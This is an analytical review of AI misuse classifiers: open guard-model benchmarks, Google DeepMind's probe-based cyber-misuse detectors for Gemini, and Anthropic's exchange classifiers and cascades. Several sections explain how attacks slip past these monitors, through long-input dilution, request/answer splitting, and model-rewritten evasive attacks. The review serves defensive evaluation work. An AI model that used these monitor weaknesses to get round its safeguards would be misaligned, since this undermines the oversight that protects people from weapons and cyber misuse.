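The instructions given to a guard could affect its accuracy more than its size does. Young ran five of the guards with seven different prompt templates, and the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. That range is nearly three times the difference between the two ShieldGemma sizes, though Young did not include the 9B model in this test. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard in the study, varied by only one point. In Young's tests, ShieldGemma missed far more than it wrongly flagged, while Wu and colleagues found the reverse. Both studies used the released models, so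 the setup or the test text must have changed how readily ShieldGemma flags content.

F1 has a similar weakness. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, as in POLY-GUARD, it works out to

$$F_1 = \frac{2D}{1 + D + F}.$$

Flagging by coin toss gives an F1 of 0.5, and flagging everything gives 0.67. Both sizes of Llama Guard 3 averaged below 0.5, so the smaller model's lead is weak evidence about the effect of size. In every field, the 1B model's detection rate was between 44% and 53% and its F1 was between 0.46 and 0.52, close to chance.

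The 8B model did very well in some fields and very badly in others. On cybersecurity, it caught 69.8% of harmful examples with an F1 of 0.816, which implies a false-positive rate of only about 1%. The 1B model caught 53.3% and, by the same calculation, flagged about half of the harmless examples. Both false-positive rates are rough estimates because the published scores are averages. On code generation, where the rules cover problems such as insecure programming patterns, the 8B model caught just 7.5% of harmful examples. The 1B model showed a "notable gain" in that field because it flagged examples roughly at random, while the 8B model hardly ever flagged anything.

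### The drop on new prompts

Most of Young's prompts came from public collections, which guard developers may have used for training. Young therefore wrote 145 new ones and compared the guards' accuracy on these with their accuracy on the 1,300 public prompts. Every guard for which the study gives both figures did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

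These two drops have different causes. By the study's totals, about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones, or 93%. A guard that rarely flags anything gets most of its accuracy from harmless prompts, and the new set has only ten of those. If each guard flagged harmless prompts at about the same rate in both sets, Llama Guard 3 8B caught roughly 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, so almost all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the changed mix. Under the same assumption, Qwen3Guard-8B went from catching about 91% of harmful prompts to about 30%, a 61-point fall that is slightly larger than its drop in accuracy.

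The mix also affects which guards appear to generalise well. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B had the smallest drops (6.5 and 9.9 points), and Young suggests that they may suit real deployments better than Qwen3Guard. Both flagged more than a third of harmless prompts, but this barely lowers accuracy on the new set, where even a guard that flagged all ten harmless prompts would lose only 7 points. Young's advice to consider smaller models, which "may generalize better", rests partly on these two small drops.

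The smaller ShieldGemma model loses its advantage on the new prompts. The 9B version scored 29.7% and the 2B version 27.6%, or 43 correct answers against 40. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the new set, so a three-prompt difference doesn't show that either model is better. Most attack categories in the set have only ten prompts each.

Young considers contamination a possible cause of the drop, meaning that developers trained on the public prompts or close copies of them, but acknowledges that this is unproven. Distribution shift or overfitting to a style of prompt could have the same effect. Whether a guard should block some of the new prompts also depends on policy. One is from a customer who asks for a late refund after a bereavement, and another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young appears to count a guard as wrong if it lets such prompts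 through. Agreement between annotators on the new set was high, but a guard's developer may never have meant to forbid either request. In that case, the miss comes from a difference between the study's labeling rule and the developer's policy, and neither a larger model nor cleaner training data would remove it.

### Families in which the larger guard won

A better comparison of sizes needs guards that share a base model and training data. Wu and colleagues list these details for each guard, and three guard families nearly meet this standard. Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard (unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark) and YuFeng-XGuard each have a small and a large version built on the same series of Qwen models, with the same reported number of training examples. Llama Guard 3 is a worse test because its 1B version comes from Llama 3.2 and its 8B version from Llama 3.1.

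The guard models classified requests, answers and reasoning traces (the steps some models write out before answering). The figures are F1 scores in percent.

| Guard family | Sizes | Requests | Answers | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B → 8B | 48.4 → 73.1 | 51.0 → 66.0 | 52.9 → 63.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B → 9B | 49.4 → 60.5 | 50.4 → 57.9 | 53.9 → 59.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B → 8B | 85.5 → 88.4 | 81.5 → 83.6 | 71.8 → 75.7 |
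| PolyGuard | 0.5B → 8B | 83.5 → 91.2 | 68.7 → 84.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B → 8B | 88.2 → 88.3 | 81.7 → 86.1 | 76.6 → 84.3 |

The larger guard always scores at least as well as the smaller one, but the gains vary greatly. The larger YuFeng-XGuard has thirteen times as many parameters as the smaller one, and it scores almost the same on requests and nearly 8 points higher on reasoning traces. PolyGuard also gains most on traces, where most guards in the study did worst. One plausible explanation is that a small guard with enough training data can handle short, direct requests, and extra size helps on longer and more ambiguous text. Qwen3Guard's results fit this explanation only weakly, and Llama Guard 3's do not fit it, since that guard gains most on requests.

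Training can matter more than size here too. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard are both built on Qwen3 models, but YuFeng-XGuard was trained on 2.8 million examples and Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million. On reasoning traces, the 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard scored slightly higher than the 8B Qwen3Guard. Wu and colleagues describe the evidence for an effect of data as suggestive, since the guards also differ in data quality and training method.

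The steady gains are averages, and they don't hold for one type of attack that disguises the text of a request. On reasoning traces from those attacks, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 38.2 at 0.5B to 15.3 at 8B, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 44.6 to 1.9, while YuFeng-XGuard's rose from 5.5 to 38.9. Both sizes of ShieldGemma had the highest score, 55.5, and their results were identical on every part of this subset. Two guards that flagged everything would produce the same pattern. A developer who chose the 8B PolyGuard for its better average would get a guard that scores worse on these attacks, though some of the smaller model's apparent skill may be indiscriminate flagging.

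There is also reason for some caution about the labels. Three language models voted on whether each text was harmful, and people reviewed only the cases in which the models could not quote valid evidence. One of the three was a Qwen model, and Qwen models or modified versions of them wrote part of the text that the guards judged. This could favour guards built on Qwen, although it wouldn't obviously favour a large one over a small one. The training data of one guard, Alibaba's 14B Octopus, certainly overlaps with the benchmark, because it includes S-Eval, the collection from which the benchmark's harmful prompts come. Octopus still scored below the 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard on requests.

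### A very small guard and a very large one

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest case for small guards. Its model has 0.3 billion parameters. Most guards write out a verdict one token at a time, but GLiGuard reads the whole text at once and scores each possible label directly, which makes it fast. On a short text, it took 26 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard-8B took 426 milliseconds on the same hardware.

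On five benchmarks of harmful requests, GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best guard, a 7B model, and 69.6 for the 27B ShieldGemma. On four benchmarks of harmful answers, it came second of seven, with an average F1 of 82.7. Fastino Labs, which built GLiGuard, also ran the comparison.

GLiGuard's average for answers depends heavily on one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and the next best guard scored 70.5. Without that benchmark, its average would be 82.1, well behind Qwen3Guard-8B at 88.6 and the 7B guard WildGuard at 88.5. Its weakest result was on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, used here with answers attached. It scored 74.3, while WildGuard scored 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues say that the model sometimes reacts to surface cues. This would be a serious fault in a weapons classifier, because ordinary chemistry questions often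 contain alarming words.

The result for requests looks more reliable, with two reservations. First, the developers chose the rule for combining GLiGuard's outputs by comparing averages on the same benchmarks they report. This added 0.7 points to the average. The chosen rule flags more text than the plain safety verdict does, and it raised the score on one benchmark by 4.3 points but lowered it on another by 4.0. Second, GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training set, and one of the five benchmarks is WildGuard's test set. WildGuard has the same advantage there, but some of the other guards may not.

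Kang and colleagues also tested a guard that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model that is presumably far larger than any of the open guards. It had the best F1 on all three kinds of social-media content, though by less than a point on two of them. It did not have the best F1 on any of the other nine sets. The researchers then took harmful examples that the five strongest guards had all caught and altered them to evade detection. The GPT-4o guard missed 64.5% of the altered examples on average, the 5B Granite Guardian missed 92.8%, and the 7B WildGuard missed only 19.8%. WildGuard's training evidently gave it an advantage that GPT-4o's general capability did not make up for.

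### From general moderation to specialist content

Harmful requests in a technical field can look innocent to a reader who doesn't know the vocabulary. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction a lender applies to an asset's value, and a guard that hasn't learned this meaning is unlikely to flag a request to hide one. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a 7B guard for finance, medicine and law, along with a test set of 2,275 examples.

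Scores on general benchmarks were a poor guide to scores on the specialist requests. ShieldGemma-9B and the original 7B Llama Guard had similar average F1 scores on six public benchmarks of harmful requests (68.4 and 69.7), but scored 17.3 and 59.3 on the specialist requests. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 both have 8 billion parameters, but Llama Guard 3 scored higher on the public benchmarks and lower on the specialist requests. OpenAI's Moderation API scored 36.7 on the public benchmarks and 0.5 on the specialist requests.

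ExpGuard scored 93.3 on the specialist requests, ahead of WildGuard's 84.4. To find the cause, Choi and colleagues retrained it without the specialist examples. Its score dropped to 85.3, about level with WildGuard, while its average on public benchmarks fell by only 0.6 points. A developer who watched only the public benchmarks would hardly have noticed the loss. The model's size stayed the same, so the specialist data closed this gap. The test favours ExpGuard, because the same process generated both the test requests and ExpGuard's training examples, and language models did most of the labelling. Specialists checked only the finance part, and they were co-authors who had worked in banking.

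ShieldGemma's collapse probably has more to do with its purpose than its capacity. Google designed it to detect four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Financial fraud fits none of these neatly. In *POLY-GUARD*, the 2B ShieldGemma had an F1 of zero on finance and law, and the 9B version scored below 3%. A larger model hardly helps with general content either. Choi and colleagues tested the 9B model, and Zaratiana and colleagues tested the 27B model. On the four public benchmarks of requests that both papers used, the two models' scores differ by less than 3 points, and the 9B model is ahead on two. The papers' figures for WildGuard on those benchmarks agree to within 0.2 points, so the comparison seems fair.

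Cybersecurity is the technical field closest to what AI developers' deployed classifiers cover, and in that field the larger guard did better in all three families that Kang and colleagues tested. ShieldGemma's score rose from 26.8 to 51.3 and Llama Guard 3's from 51.8 to 81.6. Granite Guardian's rose only from 85.0 to 87.7. Its detection rate was almost the same at both sizes, so the gain came from flagging harmless content less often. These results are easy to overlook because the paper's main finding is that scaling stagnates, but they fit Anthropic's finding that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry questions.

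None of these benchmarks focuses on chemical or biological weapons, and none compares the sizes at a fixed false-positive rate. The best guards reach their scores at settings that flag too many harmless prompts for a developer to use on all traffic. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 8.8% of the harmless prompts in Young's test, and the 8B PolyGuard flagged 9.1% of the harmless requests in Wu and colleagues'. Anthropic's target for its later classifiers was 0.1%. Two guards that perform equally well at a 9% false-positive rate could perform very differently at 0.1%, and the published scores don't show which would be better.

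## Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse detectors for Gemini

Larger guard models did better on cybersecurity in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, but at settings that flag too much harmless content for a real product. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied cyber-misuse detection for use in a product. They prompted three sizes of Gemini 2.5 (Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro) to detect misuse and compared them with probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these classifiers were given only the user's input. The results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products, although the paper gives no figures from live traffic.

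### Why cyber misuse is hard to separate from honest work

Someone who asks an AI system to find weaknesses in a piece of software may own the software and want to fix it, or may be planning to break in. The two requests can be identical, in which case no classifier that sees only the request can tell them apart. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that AI can speed up finding and patching vulnerabilities but can also help attackers exploit them.

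Ordinary programming makes the problem worse, because it looks somewhat like attack code and is far more common than security work of either kind.

### The data and the weighted error

Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks that develop over several turns. They also describe training on harmless security questions but don't say how many. They set the thresholds on a separate validation set of short attacks and ordinary prompts that did not involve coding.

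The test sets deliberately differ from the training data. The ordinary test prompts are all about coding. Some test inputs average more than 900,000 tokens, while the probes in the main comparison were trained only on short inputs. Other sets contain harmless security questions that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations, published jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to evade detection.

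To rank the classifiers, the researchers combined the error rates into one number. The paper describes a weighted average over all the test sets, but its published totals match a version that first averages within three groups:

$$E = \frac{50\,O + 2\,H + 5\,M}{57}.$$

Here $O$ is the average false-positive rate on ordinary inputs (short and long), $H$ is the average false-positive rate on harmless security content, and $M$ is the average miss rate on the five sets of attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, $O$ is 0.5%, $H$ is 16.9% and $M$ is 11.5%, which gives a weighted error of 2.04%. A classifier with a weighted error of about 2% can therefore still miss more than a tenth of attacks.

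### Three sizes of Gemini against the probes

All figures in the table are percentages. The first probe averages over every token. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The rolling probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, scores the text by its worst short stretch.

| | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling probe |
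|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless content flagged** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Very long inputs | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Security questions | 25.5 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Security conversations | 14.8 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short requests | 11.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
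| Very long inputs | 55.4 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 |
| Multi-turn conversations | 27.4 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 |
| Published jailbreaks | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Rewritten attacks | 41.8 | 20.7 | 33.9 | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| **Weighted error** | 3.71 ± 0.31 | 2.04 ± 0.35 | 2.21 ± 0.27 | 6.18 | 3.53 | 2.64 |

Kramár and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals in their graphs but don't give the numbers. The margins for the Gemini models come from applying their formula to the published error rates and the set sizes those rates imply. Some of the sets are small. Every published rate for harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so that set probably had only 61 conversations, and Flash's 19.7% would be 12 of them.

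The intervals for probes measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained another 100 copies of a probe and again picked the one that did best on the validation set. The researchers call these intervals relatively wide. Across 100 training runs, the rolling probe had a median weighted error of 2.7% and a low of 2.2%, while the attention probe had a median of 3.8% and a low of 1.8%. The best attention probe therefore had a lower error than every rolling probe. Even so, when the researchers simulated repeating the whole selection process, the rolling probe came out ahead more than 99.6% of the time.

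Flash-Lite is clearly the weakest of the three Gemini models. About half of the difference between its weighted error and Flash's comes from very long inputs, which are evidently hard for a small language model too. Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of the attacks in these inputs.

Going from Flash to Pro, which is more capable and presumably larger, did not lower the weighted error. Pro flagged less harmless content than Flash on all four harmless sets but missed more attacks on all five attack sets. A higher threshold would produce the same pattern, so it is little evidence of which model is better at telling attacks from honest work. The researchers couldn't adjust the two models to the same false-positive rate because a prompted model returns a verdict instead of a score. They tried eight other prompts, which mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, and none reduced both compared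 with the original prompt.

The order of Flash and Pro also depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the metric, which counted a miss one-fifth as much, weighted error fell steadily with size, from 1.78% for Flash-Lite to 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for Pro. The models also differ in training, and Google doesn't disclose their parameter counts. The comparison is decent evidence that Flash-Lite was too weak for this task, but it doesn't really indicate whether a model larger than Flash would help.

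The rolling probe's weighted error is somewhat higher than Flash's, but the probe takes almost no compute to run. Engels, a co-author of the paper, has written that a language model is usually the better choice for classification, and he puts efficiency first among the reasons to use a probe instead.

### How a long input hides a short attack

The averaging probe's 99.1% miss rate on long inputs follows from arithmetic. Suppose that a probe gives every token a score $s_j$ and flags an input if the average score is above 0. A harmful request takes up 20 tokens, each scoring +4, and every other token scores −1. For an input of $n$ tokens, the average is

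$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j = \frac{20 \times 4 - (n-20)}{n} = \frac{100}{n} - 1.$$

The average is +1 at 50 tokens, and the probe flags the input. The average falls to −0.9 at 1,000 tokens and −0.9999 at 900,000, which is almost the same as for a harmless input. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the averages for harmless inputs ordinarily vary by much more than 0.0001.

An attention probe gives the tokens unequal weights. With $a_j$ as a second learned score that determines how much token $j$ counts, its output is

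$$\frac{\sum_{j} e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}}.$$

The real probe adds up several such terms, called heads. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the output for the 1,000-token input is about +3.8. This explains why attention probes do well on short text. But at 900,000 tokens, the ordinary tokens together outweigh the harmful ones by 45 to 1, and the output falls to about −0.9.

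Taking the maximum over positions removes this dependence on length. In the example, $\max_j s_j$ is +4 whether the input has 50 tokens or 900,000. Kramár and colleagues call their version MultiMax:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,\big(v_h \cdot y_j\big).$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network has processed it. Each of the $H$ heads has its own learned weights $v_h$, so different heads can respond to different signs of harm.

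Taking the maximum means that any single harmless token can trigger a false positive. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the probability of a false positive on an input of $n$ tokens would be $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$, or about 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. In the published results, a probe trained with attention weights and then switched to a maximum missed none of the attacks in long inputs but flagged 44.0% of harmless long inputs. A 20-head probe that also used the maximum in training flagged 82.1%.

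The rolling probe is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and then the maximum over windows:

$$\max_{t}\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}}.$$

With equal weights, a window inside the harmful request still averages +4, while a window containing one harmless token at +4 among neighbours at −1 averages only −0.5. The rolling probe missed 3.0% of attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones, although its training data contained no long inputs. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at ones that take a maximum over positions.

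Studies of other tasks suggest that this advantage depends on text length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which concerns detecting false statements in a model's answers, found that taking the maximum beat averaging on one model by 8.1 points of AUROC for answers of up to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points for answers of up to 1,024. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that reading only the last token worked better than either method on texts of at most 512 tokens, with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the maximum and 0.85 for the average.

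### Architecture, training data and a second opinion

Changing the architecture and adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data each closed the long-input gap while keeping the classifier tiny. Adding long inputs raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations no longer fit in the memory of Google's chips. The retrained probe had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly lower than the rolling probe's 2.64%, so the change of architecture was mainly a cheaper way to get almost the same result.

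Kramár and colleagues conclude that generalising to the other shifts also takes diverse training data, which is plausible, but their evidence for it is weaker. They did not publish a version of the rolling probe trained without the 41 multi-turn attacks, so how much those examples helped is unknown, and the probe still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks. When the attention probe trained on long inputs, its miss rate fell from 35.9% to 29.3% on multi-turn attacks and from 43.4% to 35.5% on rewritten ones. Some of this improvement may come from flagging more prompts overall, because its false-positive rate on ordinary coding prompts rose from 0.3% to 0.6%.

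The researchers lowered the overall error further with a cascade, in which a probe passes some cases on to a Gemini model. When that model was Flash, the best setting passed on about 8% of cases according to the paper's main graph (about 3% according to an appendix) and had a lower error than either classifier alone. The error rose again when the probe passed on more cases than that, presumably because it was already right about many of them. The researchers estimate that a cascade can do better than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

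The cost saving is much more certain than the accuracy gain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers found the best setting by trying different thresholds on the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are. They argue that this matters little because they varied only one parameter. The share of cases passed on would probably also differ in real use, because attacks are far rarer than in the test sets.

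### What stayed open

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The rolling probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 43.4% for the attention probe it improved on. Flash did best among the classifiers in the table but still missed 20.7%. They also say that distribution shifts remain difficult for language-model classifiers as well as probes.

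They also ran a stricter test, which counted an attack as successful only if it got past the monitor and drew an answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. An automated attacker succeeded on 20% of single attempts, and on 26% after AlphaEvolve improved its instructions. Letting the attacker learn from feedback over ten turns worked no better than ten fresh attempts.

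Probes that read more positions can still be vulnerable to small changes in wording. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on text with ordinary typing errors. Combining several positions kept the loss to half a percentage point when the errors were in one place, but attention-based and maximum-based probes still lost about 3.8 points when errors were spread through the text.

The false-positive rates are also high for a product. At 0.7%, the rolling probe would flag 70,000 of 10 million ordinary coding requests, seven times Anthropic's target rate. Under the earlier weighting, in which misses counted for less, the same design flagged only 0.2% of ordinary coding prompts, but its miss rate was 10.0% rather than 3.0% on long inputs and 69.6% rather than 42.5% on rewritten attacks.

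## Anthropic's second-generation classifiers

Google DeepMind's detectors judged a request before the model answered it. Anthropic's first system also checked the answers, but the classifier that did this never received the request. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported that further testing had found attacks that got through because requests and answers were checked separately. Some produced answers that looked harmless without the request, and others used requests that looked harmless until the model began to answer them.

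At least part of this residual gap came from missing information, which a larger classifier could not have supplied. Cunningham and colleagues changed the classifier's input, and most of their paper is about reducing the compute the new design needs.

### Reading an answer with its request

An exchange classifier starts by scoring the request alone. As the protected model writes, the classifier scores the request together with the answer so far, once for each new batch of tokens. It keeps its earlier computation in memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time.

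The researchers reused the request classifier from the older design, which they had built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, instead of training a special one for this. They gave it the answers as well as the requests and dropped the answer-only classifier.

This comes close to changing only the information the classifier sees, but it also has a larger model read the answers. A smaller internal model read them in the older design, which is why the exchange classifier takes 50% more compute to run than the older pair. Testing a Haiku-sized classifier on answers alone, or the smaller model on both sides of the exchange, would have separated the effect of the added information from that of model size, but Cunningham and colleagues report neither test.

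When an answer means nothing without the request, only seeing the request could have helped the classifier. However, the researchers note that many disguised answers are recognisable from their text alone, and the larger model may have made the difference for those. Seeing the request with the answer probably helped more than the extra size, because the attacks exploited the fact that neither of the older classifiers saw the other's text. The paper's figures can't confirm this.

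### Four systems and their scores

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red teamers to attack four systems in turn. The first was a rebuilt version of the older pair, and the second was the exchange classifier. The third was a cascade that put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one, and the fourth replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

Participants looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unprotected model's answers, a method the team reused from Sharma and colleagues. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if more than five of the eight answers each scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. The researchers divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of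 queries because some systems received far more attacks than others.

| | Older pair | Exchange classifier | Cascade | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Largest classifier's starting model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Cost relative to the older pair | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
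| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.00885 | 0.00878 | 0.00505 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.010–0.032 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.0001–0.028 |
| Refusals on live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The paper does not give the intervals, but they can be calculated from the published counts by assuming that each vulnerability is an independent rare event. All four of the resulting intervals overlap.

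### How the cascade saves computation

The first stage of a cascade doesn't refuse requests, but anything it misses never reaches the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of examples from earlier red-teaming. At that threshold, about 10% of all traffic reached the second stage.

The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

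$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43.$$

The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so any large further saving had to come from there. The final system screens traffic with a probe, which costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges:

$$0 + 0.055 \times 1 = 0.055.$$

This is about an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the fall from 27.8% to 3.5% in the table. The researchers used Google's open Gemma 3 models to illustrate how little computation a probe needs. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

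Running costs fell 5.4-fold between the exchange classifier and the cascade. The updated second-stage classifier alone cut them threefold, partly through more efficient software, so cascading itself reduced them less than twofold. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) puts the final system's cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

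### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

The probe has to give a score after every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Standard training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for that paragraph towards 50%, although the paragraph contains nothing harmful.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weighted the training error at each position $t$ according to the probe's own score there, $z_t$:

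$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}.$$

A position that scores +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can therefore score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty, which suits a system where one flag ends the answer.

They also averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger a flag. Each change lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it further. Kramár and colleagues' rolling probe used windows of ten tokens for a similar reason. The best of Anthropic's probes read all of the protected model's layers and let through about 1.4% of attacks. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

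The researchers tested the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had not used in training. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade's first stage and almost as well as the larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, false positives that affect working chemists and biologists most.

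In this test, both external classifiers read the whole exchange, and the one about three times as large let fewer attacks through. Size may not be the only reason, since they started from different models, but capability evidently still matters when a classifier has the right information.

### Averaging classifiers that make different mistakes

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave the lowest attack success rate, much lower than either achieved alone. Averaging the scores of the two external classifiers gave only a modest improvement, although running both takes more compute than running one with a probe.

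The invented scores below show why. Each classifier flags any exchange that scores above 0. A and B are similar external classifiers that make the same mistakes.

| | Probe | A | B | Average of probe and A | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Attack 2 | −1 | +3 | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| Harmless question | +1 | −3 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

The probe misses one attack and flags the harmless question, and A misses the other attack. The average of the probe's and A's scores classifies all three correctly, because whenever one is wrong, the other is confidently right. The average of A's and B's scores still misses Attack 1.

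More generally, suppose that two classifiers' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average then has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Averaging two classifiers' scores halves the variance of the errors if they are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it if they are identical ($\rho = 1$). A classifier that gives harmful exchanges an average score two standard deviations above its threshold misses 2.3% of them if its errors are normally distributed. Averaging it with a second classifier of the same quality, at the same threshold, reduces the misses to 2.0% if the correlation is 0.9, to 1.0% if it is 0.5 and to 0.2% if it is zero.

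Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of classifiers ranked the jailbreak attempts. The probe's rankings and the Haiku classifier's were less alike than those of the two external classifiers. Training data can't explain this, since all of them were trained on the same kind of examples. The difference is more likely because the external classifiers use the text, while the probe uses the protected model's activations, so here too the improvement seems to come from different information.

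In the final system, an exchange that the probe passes on gets the score

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The larger classifier therefore can't simply overrule the probe. If the probe's score is +2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is +0.65. The averaging also doesn't help catch an attack that the probe scores too low to pass on to the larger classifier.

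Several details make these results look slightly better than they are. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate. On their set of weapons-related exchanges, they report that the combination beat the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of the compute. On live traffic, the system passed on 5.5% of exchanges, which implies about an eighteenth of the compute.

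The test also used old attacks that nobody had designed to get past this probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. That may be true, but the best Gemini probe still missed more than 40% of attacks that a model had rewritten to evade detection.

### What 13, 2, 5 and 1 can support

The main reported improvement from exchange classification is that it halved the vulnerability rate, but that figure is based on only two vulnerabilities found in 226,000 queries. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair of classifiers, that many queries would turn up about four on average, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

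The evidence for the final step is weaker. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Combining the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, and a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Even this result assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, but a participant who finds one weakness may well submit several versions of it.

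Cunningham and colleagues also note that the final system had the longest minimum time to a first vulnerability, 30 hours. But that minimum comes from only one vulnerability, and the quickest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quicker than a single one even if the systems are equally strong.

Other conditions changed between campaigns. The protected model changed twice, but the researchers think this matters little because the 2025 work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. Before testing the cascade, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants practice questions with grading lists, and stopped deducting credits for queries. The practice questions probably made the attackers more efficient, while the credit change may have encouraged more idle attempts, which would lower the rate. The published figures don't show which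 effect was larger.

The exchange classifier refused about half as much live traffic as the older pair, so it is unlikely to have done better just by flagging more. But the final system refused nearly 40% more than the cascade did, which could account for some of its lower vulnerability rate. The refusal rates also come from different periods and protected models. Anthropic's summary gives an 87% drop in refusals, which compares the final 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 system added to the refusal rate. The drop from the rebuilt older pair's rate is less than a third.

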